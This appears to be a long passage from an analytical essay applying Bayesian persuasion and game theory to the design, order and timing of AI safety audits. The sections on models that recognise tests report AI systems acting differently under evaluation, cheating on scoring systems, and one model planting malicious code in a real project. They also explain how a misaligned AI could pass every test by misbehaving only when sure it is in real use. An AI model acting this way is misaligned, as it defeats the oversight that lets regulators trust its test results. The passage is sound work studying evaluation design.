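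The number of audits still to come can change which one to run now. In one of Ni and colleagues' examples, the sender gains only if the receiver becomes certain, and the receiver starts with a belief of 1/3. Test A produces certainty two thirds of the time but otherwise moves the belief to 1/2, where no further test is available. Test B produces certainty only half the time but otherwise moves the belief to 2/3, where more tests are available. The sender should choose A if only one test remains, but start with B if two remain, which raises its chance of success from 2/3 to 5/6. If the number of tests is unlimited and a best plan exists, at least one best plan depends only on the receiver's current belief.

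### When someone else fixes part of the schedule

A developer might control some audits and have to accept others. Su, Subramanian and Schoenebeck (2021) study this situation in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials*. Their examples include drug trials in which the American regulator determines some of the phases, and a start-up that designs its own product demonstrations but must go through a venture capital firm's screening. The sender (here, the developer) knows the fixed tests in advance and designs the rest around them. With two phases, the hard case is when the sender designs the first test and the second is fixed.

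In the running example, suppose the law requires the noisy audit just before release, and the developer may design a public interim audit. A pass in the final audit leads to release if the probability of safety was at least 0.64 beforehand. The developer's best interim audit therefore moves the regulator's probability of safety to either 0 or 0.64. Every safe model passes it, and so do 84% of dangerous ones. The interim audit gives the regulator little information, but it raises the chance of release from zero to 0.675. The regulator still gains nothing, since the probability of safety at each release is exactly 0.8.

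If the law puts the noisy audit first and lets the developer design the last one, the chance of release rises to 0.75, the same as with no mandatory audit. The noisy audit moves the belief to 0.771 or 0.2, and the developer can adapt its own test to either. The order of the audits can therefore matter to the developer even when the model doesn't change, although both orders are worth zero to the regulator.

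A stronger mandatory audit protects the regulator better. If the fixed final audit is the ordinary one from the first section, which passes 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, the regulator's payoff is 0.22 without an interim audit. The developer's best interim audit raises the chance of release from 0.62 to 0.65 but leaves that payoff unchanged. By Good's result on free evidence, the extra public audit can't make the regulator worse off.

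Waiving the final audit for some models can undo this protection. Su and colleagues prove that if one of the two possible second-phase tests is uninformative, the sender does as well as if it faced no fixed test. Suppose a model is exempt from the final audit if it passes an interim audit that the developer designs. The developer would use its best single test from the last section as the interim audit, and the regulator would release every model that passed. Only models already known to be dangerous would face the strict final audit. The chance of release would be 0.75 again, and the regulator's payoff would be zero however good the final audit was.

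### When the second audit repeats the first one's mistakes

Two passes brought the probability of safety to 0.884 because the runs erred independently. If instead any model that passed the first run were certain to pass the second, the second pass would be equally likely for safe and dangerous models, so it wouldn't change the odds. The probability of safety would stay at 0.771, the regulator would refuse, and the two audits together would be worth zero.

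Most real cases will lie in between. Suppose the second audit simply repeats the first result with probability $c$, and otherwise gives a fresh, independent result. The regulator's payoff from releasing after two passes is

$$0.6\times0.9\,(0.9+0.1c)-4\times0.4\times0.4\,(0.4+0.6c)=0.23-0.33c.$$

At $c=0.5$ the value is 0.065, less than a third of what it is with no repetition. When $c$ is above about 0.70, the regulator refuses even after two passes.

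This can make a less accurate test the better choice for the second audit. Suppose 90% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones pass a different test, whose errors are independent of the first test's. It is a poor test by itself, but passing both tests would raise the probability of safety to 0.835, and the pair would be worth 0.10. A second run of the more accurate test would be worth less if it repeated the first result at least 40% of the time. A regulator that can pay for two audits should therefore ask what the second could catch that the first would miss.

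Some errors that repeat across audits have mundane causes. In an account of cheating in its evaluations, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a cyber test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. Even a very capable model will fail such a test on every run. AISI also treats its count of cheating attempts as a lower bound, because its automated monitor may miss some. If the monitor misses a certain kind of cheating every time, repeating the evaluation won't reveal it.

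### Models that recognise tests

A more serious shared error arises when a model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. All audits that rely on observing the model in artificial situations could then be wrong in the same direction, even if different auditors designed them. Measurements from late 2026 show that this recognition is common, but provide much less clear evidence of how far it changes behaviour.

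AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) is mainly about overseeing models in use, but it also draws on the institute's pre-release tests. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

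The question of whether the situation was real came up in 96% of runs. The model may have decided that it was real, or behaved the same way regardless. Still, an auditor who ran that test a hundred times couldn't safely treat the results as independent, because nearly all of them involved the same suspicion.

Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring influence on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signs of test awareness connect to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic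 gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A regulator would need to know this, because a pass could overstate the model's safety if awareness made it more cautious, or understate it if awareness made it less cautious.

In a small experiment, another Anthropic model cheated less when told it was in a benchmark. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, and compared runs with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

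Across all such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as the next most honest model, Opus 5.5. But it exploited the flaws in the scoring system of an ordinary coding task, and peralice's impression is that it does this kind of thing about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, an auditor who relied only on tempting environments would have overestimated the improvement, and adding more of them wouldn't have corrected the error. The before-and-after comparison comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

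Evaluations can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it if the purpose was wrong. The models that most often guessed the wrong purpose had the largest gaps between evaluations and real use.

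Recognizing a test can therefore make a well-behaved model look dangerous, or a dangerous model look well-behaved. Either way, the errors are correlated, since a model that misreads one evaluation will probably misread similar ones. This finding may differ from peralice's because of the models or the tasks. The two are compatible, since the word "benchmark" more or less reveals the purpose of a tempting environment.

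Improvement between models is ambiguous in the same way. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they tested afterwards, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved them, or they may have realised they were being evaluated. In the example's terms, AISI and Anthropic disagree about how often a dangerous model would pass, and without that number a pass has no definite meaning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation of its assessment that awareness of evaluations may be more widespread than the company believes.

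When a model suspects it is being tested, a failure loses less of its value as evidence than a pass does. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right for attacks, but Hsu and Arnesen's results are a reason for caution with milder failures, some of which may come from misunderstanding the task.

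### Whether more tests help against a strategic model

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use game theory in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* to examine how informative a passed test is if a misaligned AI adapts to the tests. Their argument requires only that the AI act as if it reasoned strategically. A diesel car does this when its software detects an emissions test and cuts emissions until the test ends.

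In their example, a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned. It runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it never writes insecure code on purpose in them. If a misaligned assistant wrote such code at random 1% of the time, passing every test would reduce the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise every test and cares only about what happens after release, it will pass them all, so the probability stays at 50%.

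The first calculation fails if even a small share of misaligned assistants can recognise the tests. Suppose one in ten can. After 1,000 passes, the odds of misalignment are about 1 to 10, a probability of 9%, and another thousand passes would hardly change them, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from assistants that would pass any number of these tests.

When the audit is noisy, additional passes can eventually lower the probability that a model is safe. Suppose a fifth of dangerous models recognise the audit and always pass, while the others pass a quarter of the time, independently on each run. Overall, 40% of dangerous models still pass a single audit, as before. The probability of safety rises from 0.771 after one pass to 0.829 after two and 0.837 after three. It then falls, reaching 0.799 after six passes in a row, just below what the regulator requires. Safe models fail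 one audit in ten, so a long run of passes increasingly suggests a dangerous model that recognises the audit. A real regulator could rarely make this inference, because it wouldn't know how often each kind of model fails, but the example shows that repetition can stop helping after only three passes.

Kovařík and colleagues also consider tests that an AI can't distinguish from real use, so it has to misbehave at the same rate in both. If good behaviour after release is worth nothing to the AI, it has to misbehave often enough to gain from release but rarely enough to pass the tests. With about 1,000 tests, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing them all. If released, it would introduce about ten security flaws on average over 10,000 uses. With 10,000 tests, its chance of passing would still be 37%, but the average would fall to about one flaw because the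 AI would have to misbehave less often.

They warn against concluding that enough tests can make the harm as small as anyone likes. Evaluators may overlook some kinds of harm, and an AI may sometimes be certain that it is in real use. The second possibility matters most for how many audits to run. Suppose the AI sees one of three things on each task: no clue, a clue that could occur only in a test, or a clue that could occur only in real use. If real use usually contains a clue, the AI can behave well whenever it is unsure and misbehave only when it is certain that it is in real use. It then passes every test, however many there are. If tests often contain clues and real use seldom does, the AI has more reason to misbehave when it sees no clue, so more tests help because a test without a clue can catch it.

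Both cases involve partial recognition, so an auditor can't decide whether to test a model again just from how often it suspects a test. The auditor would also need to know how often the model can be sure that a situation is real. Anthropic and AISI measured suspicion during tests, which is easier to observe. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mixture of fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. Monitoring real use provides evidence that artificial tests can't, but evidence from public use arrives too late to inform the decision to release the model.

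## When the parties disagree, update differently or commission rival tests

In the examples so far, the regulator applies Bayes' rule without error, starts from the same probability of safety as the developer, and mostly sees tests that one party has designed. In practice, officials may give evidence too little weight, developers may trust their own models more than regulators do, and independent testers may publish results that a developer dislikes. Each of these can make repeated audits lead to a different outcome than a single audit, sometimes a worse one for the regulator.

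### Regulators who misjudge evidence

A regulator with two audit results can update its belief after each one, or read both together and update once. An updating rule is divisible if the two methods always lead to the same belief. Bayes' rule is divisible, as the replacement proof showed.

Economists often describe mistaken updating with a rule named after Grether. If $o$ is the odds of safety before a result and $L$ is the ratio that Bayes' rule would multiply them by, the odds afterwards are

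$$o' = o^{\alpha}L^{\beta}.$$

Bayes' rule is the case where both exponents are 1. If $\beta$ is below 1, the regulator gives new evidence too little weight, and if $\alpha$ is below 1, it gives its earlier belief too little weight. Two results that arrive one after the other produce odds of $o^{\alpha^2}L_1^{\alpha\beta}L_2^{\beta}$, while the same results in one report produce $o^{\alpha}L_1^{\beta}L_2^{\beta}$. The two are guaranteed to match only if $\alpha=1$. A regulator that takes the square root of every likelihood ratio ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=1/2$) is therefore biased but still divisible.

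Kobayashi found that timing never matters only if the updating rule is divisible, and divisibility is also sufficient. If a rule is not divisible, the sender strictly prefers either a single test or a sequence in at least one setting. The theorem covers rules that distort the Bayesian answer in a way that depends only on that answer and the prior. The rule must also meet some regularity conditions, such as continuity, and must give the same belief after conclusive evidence whatever the prior was.

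An updating rule that isn't divisible may still make no difference in a particular case. In the example of the prosecutor and the judge, a judge who gives too much weight to earlier beliefs ($\alpha>1$) has a rule that isn't divisible, yet the prosecutor gains nothing from a sequence of tests. If the judge gives earlier beliefs too little weight, the prosecutor can benefit even from tests that contain no information, because each update pulls the judge's belief towards 50%, the threshold for conviction. With enough of these tests, the prosecutor can make conviction almost certain.

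Something similar could happen with AI audits. With $\alpha=0.5$, a regulator that gave a model a 10% chance of being safe would move to 25% after one empty audit and 37% after two. In the running example, though, empty audits would hurt the developer, because they would lower the regulator's belief that the model is safe from 0.6 towards 0.5.

Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, mostly illustrate their results with a different bias, in which the receiver moves only part of the way from its old belief to the one Bayes' rule gives. This bias is not divisible. Suppose our regulator moves halfway. A pass in a perfect audit takes it from 0.6 to 0.8, which is just enough for release. A weaker pass would not be enough, so the developer's best single audit is the perfect one, and the chance of release is 0.6.

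With two audits, the developer can do better. Suppose all safe models and 30% of dangerous ones pass the first audit. After a pass, Bayes' rule puts the probability of safety at 0.833, but the regulator moves only to 0.717. All safe models and a third of the remaining dangerous ones then pass the second audit. Starting from 0.717, Bayes' rule gives 0.884, but the regulator moves only to just over 0.8. It releases every safe model and 10% of dangerous ones.

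If the regulator had received the two passes in one report, it would have refused. Bayes' rule gives 0.94 for the combined evidence, but the regulator would have moved only halfway there from 0.6, to 0.77.

The table compares this regulator with two divisible ones. The payoffs depend on whether the models are actually safe or dangerous, whatever the regulator believes.

| How the regulator updates | Chance of release, developer's best single audit | Regulator's payoff | Chance of release, two audits | Regulator's payoff |
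|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Square root of each ratio | 0.66 | 0.375 | 0.66 | 0.375 |
| Halfway to the Bayesian answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

Under-reaction protects the regulator from a developer that designs its own audit, because the regulator in effect demands more evidence than its own interests require. Splitting the audit weakens this protection if the regulator moves its belief only halfway to where the evidence warrants. The developer's chance of release rises by 0.04, and the regulator's payoff falls by 0.16. But if the two imperfect tests were the only ones available, splitting them would raise the regulator's payoff from zero to 0.44, because without the split it would wrongly refuse every model. Who gains from splitting therefore depends on what the developer would have done with a single audit.

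Azrieli and Das show that it is common for the sender to gain from a sequence of tests. They consider receivers that repeated evidence eventually convinces, though never with complete certainty. Each receiver has two possible actions, and the sender always wants the one the receiver would not take without new evidence. The sender gains from a sequence in every such setting if and only if the receiver's old belief always lies between the beliefs a test might lead to. The halfway rule meets this condition.

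Part of the gain from repeated testing comes from continuing after a failure. In Azrieli and Das's version of the courtroom, the judge starts at a 25% probability of guilt, convicts at 50%, and moves only halfway from the prior to the Bayesian posterior. The best single test leads to a conviction a third of the time. When it proves the defendant innocent, the judge still puts the probability of guilt at 12.5%. The prosecutor can then order further tests that occasionally incriminate an innocent person, and wait for enough of these errors to accumulate. No sequence of tests can raise the chance of conviction above 62.5%. For AI audits, the equivalent is a developer that keeps requesting new tests of a model that has conclusively failed, which would be pointless if the regulator were Bayesian.

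Repeating an audit helps both sides if they want the same thing. Suppose the regulator moves only a quarter of the way towards the Bayesian answer and a perfect audit shows that a model is safe. The regulator's belief that the model is safe rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and it wrongly refuses to release the model. If the auditor presents the same conclusive evidence twice more, the belief rises to 0.775 and then 0.831, and the regulator releases the model. Three perfect audits are therefore worth 0.6 to this regulator, and one is worth nothing. A regulator that used Bayes' formula would need only one.

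A different mistake is correlation neglect, which means treating related results as independent. Azrieli and Das point to earlier work showing that a sender can then produce almost any belief by sending many suitably correlated signals. Suppose a second run of the last section's noisy audit always repeats the first result. A regulator that overlooks this will take two passes to mean a probability of 0.884, when the true figure is 0.771. It will release 70% of models, and its expected payoff under the true probabilities will be −0.10. With one run it would have refused them all and received zero. Good's result that free evidence can't hurt therefore does not apply to a regulator that misreads the evidence.

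### Disagreement about how safe the model is

A developer and a regulator may both follow Bayes' rule and still start from different priors. *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement* (Rivera Mora and Rodriguez, 2025) studies how such a difference affects a seller of information. The seller offers tests one at a time, each at a posted price. It can commit to reporting the current test honestly but not to what it will offer later, much like a developer that can't promise later tests. If the seller and buyer share a prior, selling in stages brings in no more revenue than selling all the information at once, but if their priors differ, the seller expects to earn more by selling in stages.

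In their example, a manager has to decide whether to update a firewall. The right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the manager is 90% sure which is right. A perfect test would raise the manager's expected payoff from 0.9 to 1, so the manager will pay at most 0.1 for it. The seller of the test thinks each decision is equally likely to be right.

The seller does best by starting with a free test that always casts doubt on the manager's view if the view is wrong, and does so one time in nine if it is right. If the test casts doubt, the manager thinks the odds are even and will pay 0.5 for a perfect test. If it doesn't, the manager is certain the view is right and buys nothing.

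The manager thinks there is a 20% chance of doubt and so expects to pay 0.1. The seller thinks the chance is five in nine and so expects to receive about 0.28. The free test makes money because the two sides disagree about how often it will lead to a sale. If the seller agreed with the manager, it would also expect 0.1.

With two states, as in this example, each extra round raises the seller's expected revenue, which can never exceed 0.5 here. The manager expects the information to be worth exactly what it costs, however many rounds there are. An outsider whose belief lies halfway between the seller's and the manager's would expect the manager to pay 0.10 with one round and 0.19 with two. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez therefore find that a regulator protecting the buyer would prefer fewer rounds and might even ban free samples.

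The manager learns the truth under either schedule, so only the payments differ. This limits what carries over to AI audits. Suppose the developer thinks its model is 90% likely to be safe, the regulator thinks 60%, and both know the pass rates of every test. The developer's best single test is the same as before, but the developer now expects release with probability 0.94, while the regulator still expects it with probability 0.75. Splitting the test into stages changes neither probability, so disagreement about safety alone does not make an interim audit useful for the release decision.

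The disagreement does affect which conditions the two sides will accept. Suppose the regulator proposes a six-month delay for any model that fails the ordinary audit from the first section. The developer thinks failure has a 17% chance, so it expects about one month of delay. The regulator thinks the chance is 38% and expects more than two months. A confident developer might accept this proposal more readily than a fixed two-month delay. This applies the same idea to bargaining and needs only one audit. The seller uses stages because it can't make the price of a test depend on the result, whereas a regulator may be able to write rules that do depend on the result.

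The rest of the selling model fits AI audits poorly. Nobody sells information to a regulator in this way. The seller also doesn't care what the manager does about the firewall, whereas a developer wants its model released. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez assume that both sides agree on how often each result occurs in each state, but AISI and Anthropic disagreed about this in their dispute over newer models.

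### A developer and an independent tester

A second party that designs tests can change the outcome much more. Suppose an independent tester wants the regulator to refuse the model whether or not it is safe, and can run any test the developer can. If the developer runs its favourite test, three quarters of models reach a probability of safety of exactly 0.8. The tester can then publish the result of a test that proves one safe model in a hundred to be safe and gives every other model the same result. Models that get this second result have a 0.798 probability of being safe, so the regulator refuses them.

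The developer can avoid this by running a perfect audit, because the regulator's belief about each model then ends at 0 or 1 and no later test can change it. The chance of release is 0.6, compared with 0.75 if the developer were the only one testing, and the regulator's payoff rises from zero to 0.6. Koessler and colleagues show that when two designers have opposite interests and can each run any test of the same question, full disclosure is an equilibrium whether they move at the same time, in a fixed order or with no fixed last round.

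The tester doesn't have to be so hostile. Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, study several senders with any mixture of interests who test the same question in turn, each seeing the earlier tests. They give a condition under which every equilibrium reveals the truth. Only the uncertain beliefs at the corners of the regions where the receiver prefers each action need to be checked. At each of these, at least one sender must prefer full disclosure to leaving the receiver with that belief.

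In the running example, the only such belief is 0.8. A tester who shares the regulator's payoffs has an expected payoff of zero if the regulator releases at that belief, and 0.8 if the truth comes out first. This tester prefers the truth to come out, so the developer must disclose everything. Even a tester who gains from each release meets the condition, as long as they would lose overall from the release of a dangerous model. A tester who profits from every release, dangerous or not, would let the developer's lenient test stand.

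The independent tester may never have to run a test. Li and Norman prove that any equilibrium outcome can also arise with only the first sender providing information, because the others have no reason to add to it. The audit record could then show one thorough test by the developer and no independent ones, even though the developer was thorough because the tester could respond. A regulator could get the same result by ordering one perfect audit, so the independent tester matters most when the regulator can't control the audit's design.

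All this depends on the tester having strong tests. If the tester can only run the noisy audit, the outcome is the same as under the fixed final audit in the last section, which left the regulator with nothing.

Adding a tester can also reduce the information a regulator gets. In one of Li and Norman's examples, a receiver choosing among several actions starts with a belief above 2/3, say 0.8, that one of two states is true. A sender acting alone would move that belief to certainty 60% of the time and to 1/2 otherwise. If a second sender can respond, they would split a belief of 1/2 into 0 and 2/3, which the first sender wants to avoid. The first sender instead moves the belief to certainty only 40% of the time and to 2/3 otherwise. If the two senders swap places, the receiver always learns the true state. Li and Norman find that, except in cases of exact indifference, adding a sender at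 the start never makes the outcome less informative, while adding one later can.

Giving the same senders more turns has much less effect. Li and Norman show that the first sender can gain from an additional turn, but no other sender needs to move more than once. A sender with unrestricted tests can put everything useful into its last turn. Li and Norman suggest that repeated rebuttals in courts and debates must have other explanations, such as limits on how much one argument can convey. For AI audits, this is a reason to give a tester one good opportunity to respond rather than several rounds, unless each round allows only a limited test.

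Li and Norman also find that senders who act in sequence never produce a less uncertain outcome than senders who choose their tests at the same time, again leaving aside exact indifference. With two states, acting at the same time is at least as informative. The last sender prefers the sequence because it can respond to everyone else. The comparison assumes that senders don't randomise and can correlate their tests freely. Li and Norman give examples where the sequence is more informative when those assumptions fail.

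### When the two sides test different things

A developer and a tester may each be able to test only part of what makes a model safe. Suppose a model is safe if and only if it has no dangerous aims (probability 2/3) and its safeguards hold (probability 0.9). If these are independent, the probability of safety is 0.6, as before. Only the developer can test for dangerous aims, and only the tester can test the safeguards. The tester always wants the release to be refused.

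The order of the tests matters here, as it does in the models of Koessler and colleagues. Suppose the developer goes last. Half the time, the tester's result leaves the probability that the safeguards hold just below 0.8, which rules out release. The other half, the tester proves that the safeguards hold, and the developer then runs a lenient test that brings the probability that the model is safe to exactly 0.8. The overall chance of release is 0.42, and the regulator gains nothing. If the tester goes last, the developer's best strategy is to reveal fully whether the model has dangerous aims. The regulator then releases a third of models, all of them safe, and its payoff is 0.33. This regulator should therefore let the tester go last.

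In what Koessler and colleagues call long information design, both sides can keep publishing tests until a round in which neither adds anything, so neither is guaranteed the last word. If their tests are unrestricted and the value of the game changes smoothly with beliefs, there is an equilibrium in which disclosure ends after one round, but with limited tests the number of rounds may have no upper bound.

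They apply this to two companies that demonstrate competing products to a buyer, who wants the one more likely to be a good match. Suppose the probabilities of a good match are 0.5 and 0.4. With full information, the buyer would get a good match 70% of the time. The outcome depends on the rules:

| Rules for demonstrations | Buyer's chance of a good match |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| No fixed last round | 0.50 |
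| One round, both companies at once | 0.63 |
| One turn each, in either order | 0.70 |

With no fixed last round, the company that is behind runs a test that either raises its product's chance of being a good match to 0.5, level with its rival's, or shows that the product is a bad match. The leader runs no test. Neither tries to get further ahead, because the other could respond with another test. The buyer always ends up choosing a product with a 0.5 chance of being a good match, so the tests don't help the buyer. A fixed last turn prevents this because the company that moves last will pull ahead if it can, and the earlier one, expecting this, must disclose more.

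Two AI companies competing for one government contract would fit this model better than a developer and its tester do. The buyer in this case gains from a deadline, and Koessler and colleagues find more generally in this application that the buyer does best by letting the company with the better initial prospects go last. A regulator could set such a deadline and order of turns for tests in the final weeks before release, since these models don't require the tests to be months apart.

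## When decisions come before the final audit and testing takes time

Every test discussed so far could take place in the last week before release, because nobody had to decide anything earlier. In practice, a developer decides months before release whether employees may use a model, whether to keep training it and how much more to spend on testing. A final audit comes too late to improve these decisions.

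### What an early warning is worth

Suppose a company uses its model internally during the second half of development. If the model is dangerous, this does expected harm of 1, on the same scale as the payoffs from release. An interim audit at the halfway point catches 70% of dangerous models and raises no false alarms, and the company stops using the model after an alarm. The chance that the model is dangerous is 0.4, so the audit prevents expected harm of

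$$0.4\times 0.7\times 1 = 0.28.$$

If the interim audit costs 0.1, its net value is 0.18. Even a perfect final audit can't recover this amount, because the harm has already happened by then. If nobody would act on an alarm, the interim audit prevents no harm and still costs 0.1.

An interim audit is worth less the later it takes place. If the harm builds up evenly, an audit three quarters of the way through development reduces the harm by only 0.14. After about 82% of the development time, the audit's cost exceeds the harm it prevents.

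One early audit may be enough, as with METR's concern about internal use. If the model stayed the same after the halfway point, a perfect audit then would prevent all the internal harm and settle the release decision.

The figure of 0.28 also assumes that the company would use the model internally if there were no audit. Whether that is the right choice depends on how useful a safe model is. If internal use of a safe model is worth 1, going ahead without an audit is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the audit adds 0.28 by stopping some dangerous models. If internal use is worth only 0.5, a cautious company would not go ahead without an audit. It would go ahead after a clean result, so the audit adds 0.3 − 0.12 = 0.18. If internal use is worth 0.1, even a clean result would not justify it, so the audit adds nothing.

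These sums include harm to everybody, but a company may consider only the harm it bears itself. A dangerous model can still be useful to the company, for example by writing code. If the company gains 0.5 from using such a model and bears a tenth of the harm, it will keep using the model after an alarm. The audit then protects the public only if someone else can stop internal use.

Tests take time, which is another reason to start them early. Suppose each run of the noisy audit from the earlier section takes a month, and the regulator wants three passes. If the runs begin when development ends, every model that passes comes out three months late. If each released model loses 0.05 in value for every month of delay, the regulator's payoff falls from 0.335 to about 0.27. Running the audits during development avoids the delay, as long as the results still apply to the finished model.

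### Why a developer may prefer to test late

If the developer designs the tests, an interim decision gives it a reason to care about their timing. Suppose the regulator can stop internal use as well as release, and internal use of a safe model is worth 1 to the regulator. The regulator then allows internal use if the probability that the model is safe is at least 0.5. That probability starts at 0.6, so the developer needs no evidence to get internal use allowed.

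The test that gives the developer the best chance of release fails a quarter of all models, and all the models that fail are dangerous. If the developer ran this test halfway through development, the regulator would stop internal use of those models. The developer therefore waits until the end, when it has already benefited from internal use and still has a 0.75 chance of release. The regulator would gain 0.25 if the same test were run at the halfway point.

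The developer behaves differently if the regulator is harder to satisfy. Suppose internal use of a safe model is worth only 3/7 to the regulator, which raises the required probability to 0.7. The developer now needs some evidence early and more evidence later:

| Schedule | Chance of internal use | Chance of release | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's best release test, at the end | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
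| The same test, halfway through | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Early test leading to 0 or 0.7, then a final test leading to 0 or 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0 |

If the developer values internal use and release equally, it does better with the two tests in the last row than with any single test. The replacement theorem fails here because the regulator makes two decisions at different times, and each requires a different amount of evidence. The regulator would prefer the single test at the halfway point, which is stricter than the internal-use decision requires.

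### When the receiver can stop waiting

The decisions in these examples have fixed dates. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) studies a receiver who chooses when to decide. The sender runs a sequence of tests, and after each result the receiver either waits for more or takes an action it can't reverse. The sender and receiver may both care about when the receiver acts, as well as about the action and the truth. The receiver keeps waiting only if the information still to come is worth the delay.

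If the sender can make binding promises about the whole plan, including later tests, it can merge all the messages that lead the receiver to wait into one instruction to keep waiting. A receiver who would have waited after each of those messages will also wait without knowing which one applies. With such a commitment, an interim result that doesn't lead to an immediate decision is therefore unnecessary.

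Without such promises, interim results can be useful. In *Attention Capture*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022) give an example of a designer who wants a decision maker to wait. The decision maker gives one of two possible states a probability of 1/3, and loses 1 by acting on the wrong state and 1/9 for each period of waiting. Deciding immediately has an expected loss of 1/3, so the decision maker will wait at most three periods to learn the true state.

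If the designer can commit to a plan in advance, it can say nothing for two periods and reveal everything in the third. But when the third period comes, the decision maker is as uncertain as at the start, and the time it has already spent waiting no longer affects its choice. Without commitment, the designer could then postpone the disclosure and keep the decision maker waiting longer. A decision maker who foresees this would not wait at all.

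The designer can solve this problem by releasing some of the information in each period:

| Periods elapsed | Possible probabilities of the first state | Expected loss from deciding now | Cost of waiting for the full truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/9 |
| 1 | 2/9 or 7/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| 2 | 1/9 or 8/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

After two periods, the decision maker will wait only one more period, so the designer would gain nothing by postponing the answer. The decision maker learns as much as under the silent plan and learns it on the same date.

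Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that their model always has an optimal plan in which the designer has no better way to continue at any point the plan can reach. In the example, the decision maker is indifferent between deciding and waiting at each point. If the designer could gain by switching to another continuation that still kept the decision maker waiting, it could have included that continuation in the original plan. The decision maker would have been at least as willing to wait in earlier periods, so the original plan would not have been optimal. The argument depends on the designer being unable to take back information the decision maker already has.

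Hébert and Zhong (2026), in *Engagement Maximization*, find another way to do without commitment. They model a platform that wants to keep a user with limited attention engaged for as long as possible. The platform sends rare but decisive signals, and the user stays as uncertain as at the start until one arrives. With this strategy, the platform earns as much as if it could commit to everything in advance.

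Whether interim information is needed depends partly on how the two sides feel about not knowing when the decision will come. Koh and colleagues show that if both sides tolerate or like this uncertainty, which depends on how their payoffs curve over time, the best plan leaves the receiver just willing to wait at each moment. The sender then only needs to tell the receiver to keep waiting, even if the sender cannot commit. If both sides dislike the uncertainty, the best plan begins with a period when nobody decides, and the sender must send informative messages during that period to make its later promises believable.

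A public safety institute that wants a company to delay a release, but can't forbid it, would be in a position analogous to the designer's. Monthly results could persuade the company that the institute will finish its work on time. The institute would have to control its evidence very precisely, because a first result that was too conclusive would lead the company to decide at once.

AI developers usually have the opposite motive, because they want an early release. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) covers both motives and mentions drug companies that run trials to influence the American regulator. An informed party that wants delay does best by promising full disclosure later. Without commitment, this promise is credible only if the party's bias is small. Otherwise, the party releases information gradually. A party that wants early action can't commit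 to staying quiet, so it discloses immediately and is worse off for it.

Commitment matters more here than in *Attention Capture*, but the models differ. In Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov's model, as Koh and colleagues describe it, the size of the market also changes publicly while the receiver waits. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem doesn't include outside news of this kind.

### When waiting costs both sides

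In the running example, the developer's best test leaves the regulator with an expected payoff of zero. If waiting for the result reduces that payoff at all, the regulator would do better to refuse at once. A developer that could commit to a more demanding test could fix this. If waiting reduces the regulator's payoff by 0.1, a test that all safe models and 31% of dangerous ones pass just offsets the loss and gives a 72.5% chance of release.

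In Che, Kim and Mierendorff's *Keeping the Listener Engaged*, the sender can't make this commitment. Time runs continuously, and at each moment the sender chooses a small test or pauses. Both sides pay while a test runs, both see its result, and the receiver may then act or wait. The sender can look for good or bad news of any strength, but stronger news takes longer to arrive. If the current belief is $p$, news that would move it to $q$ arrives at the rate

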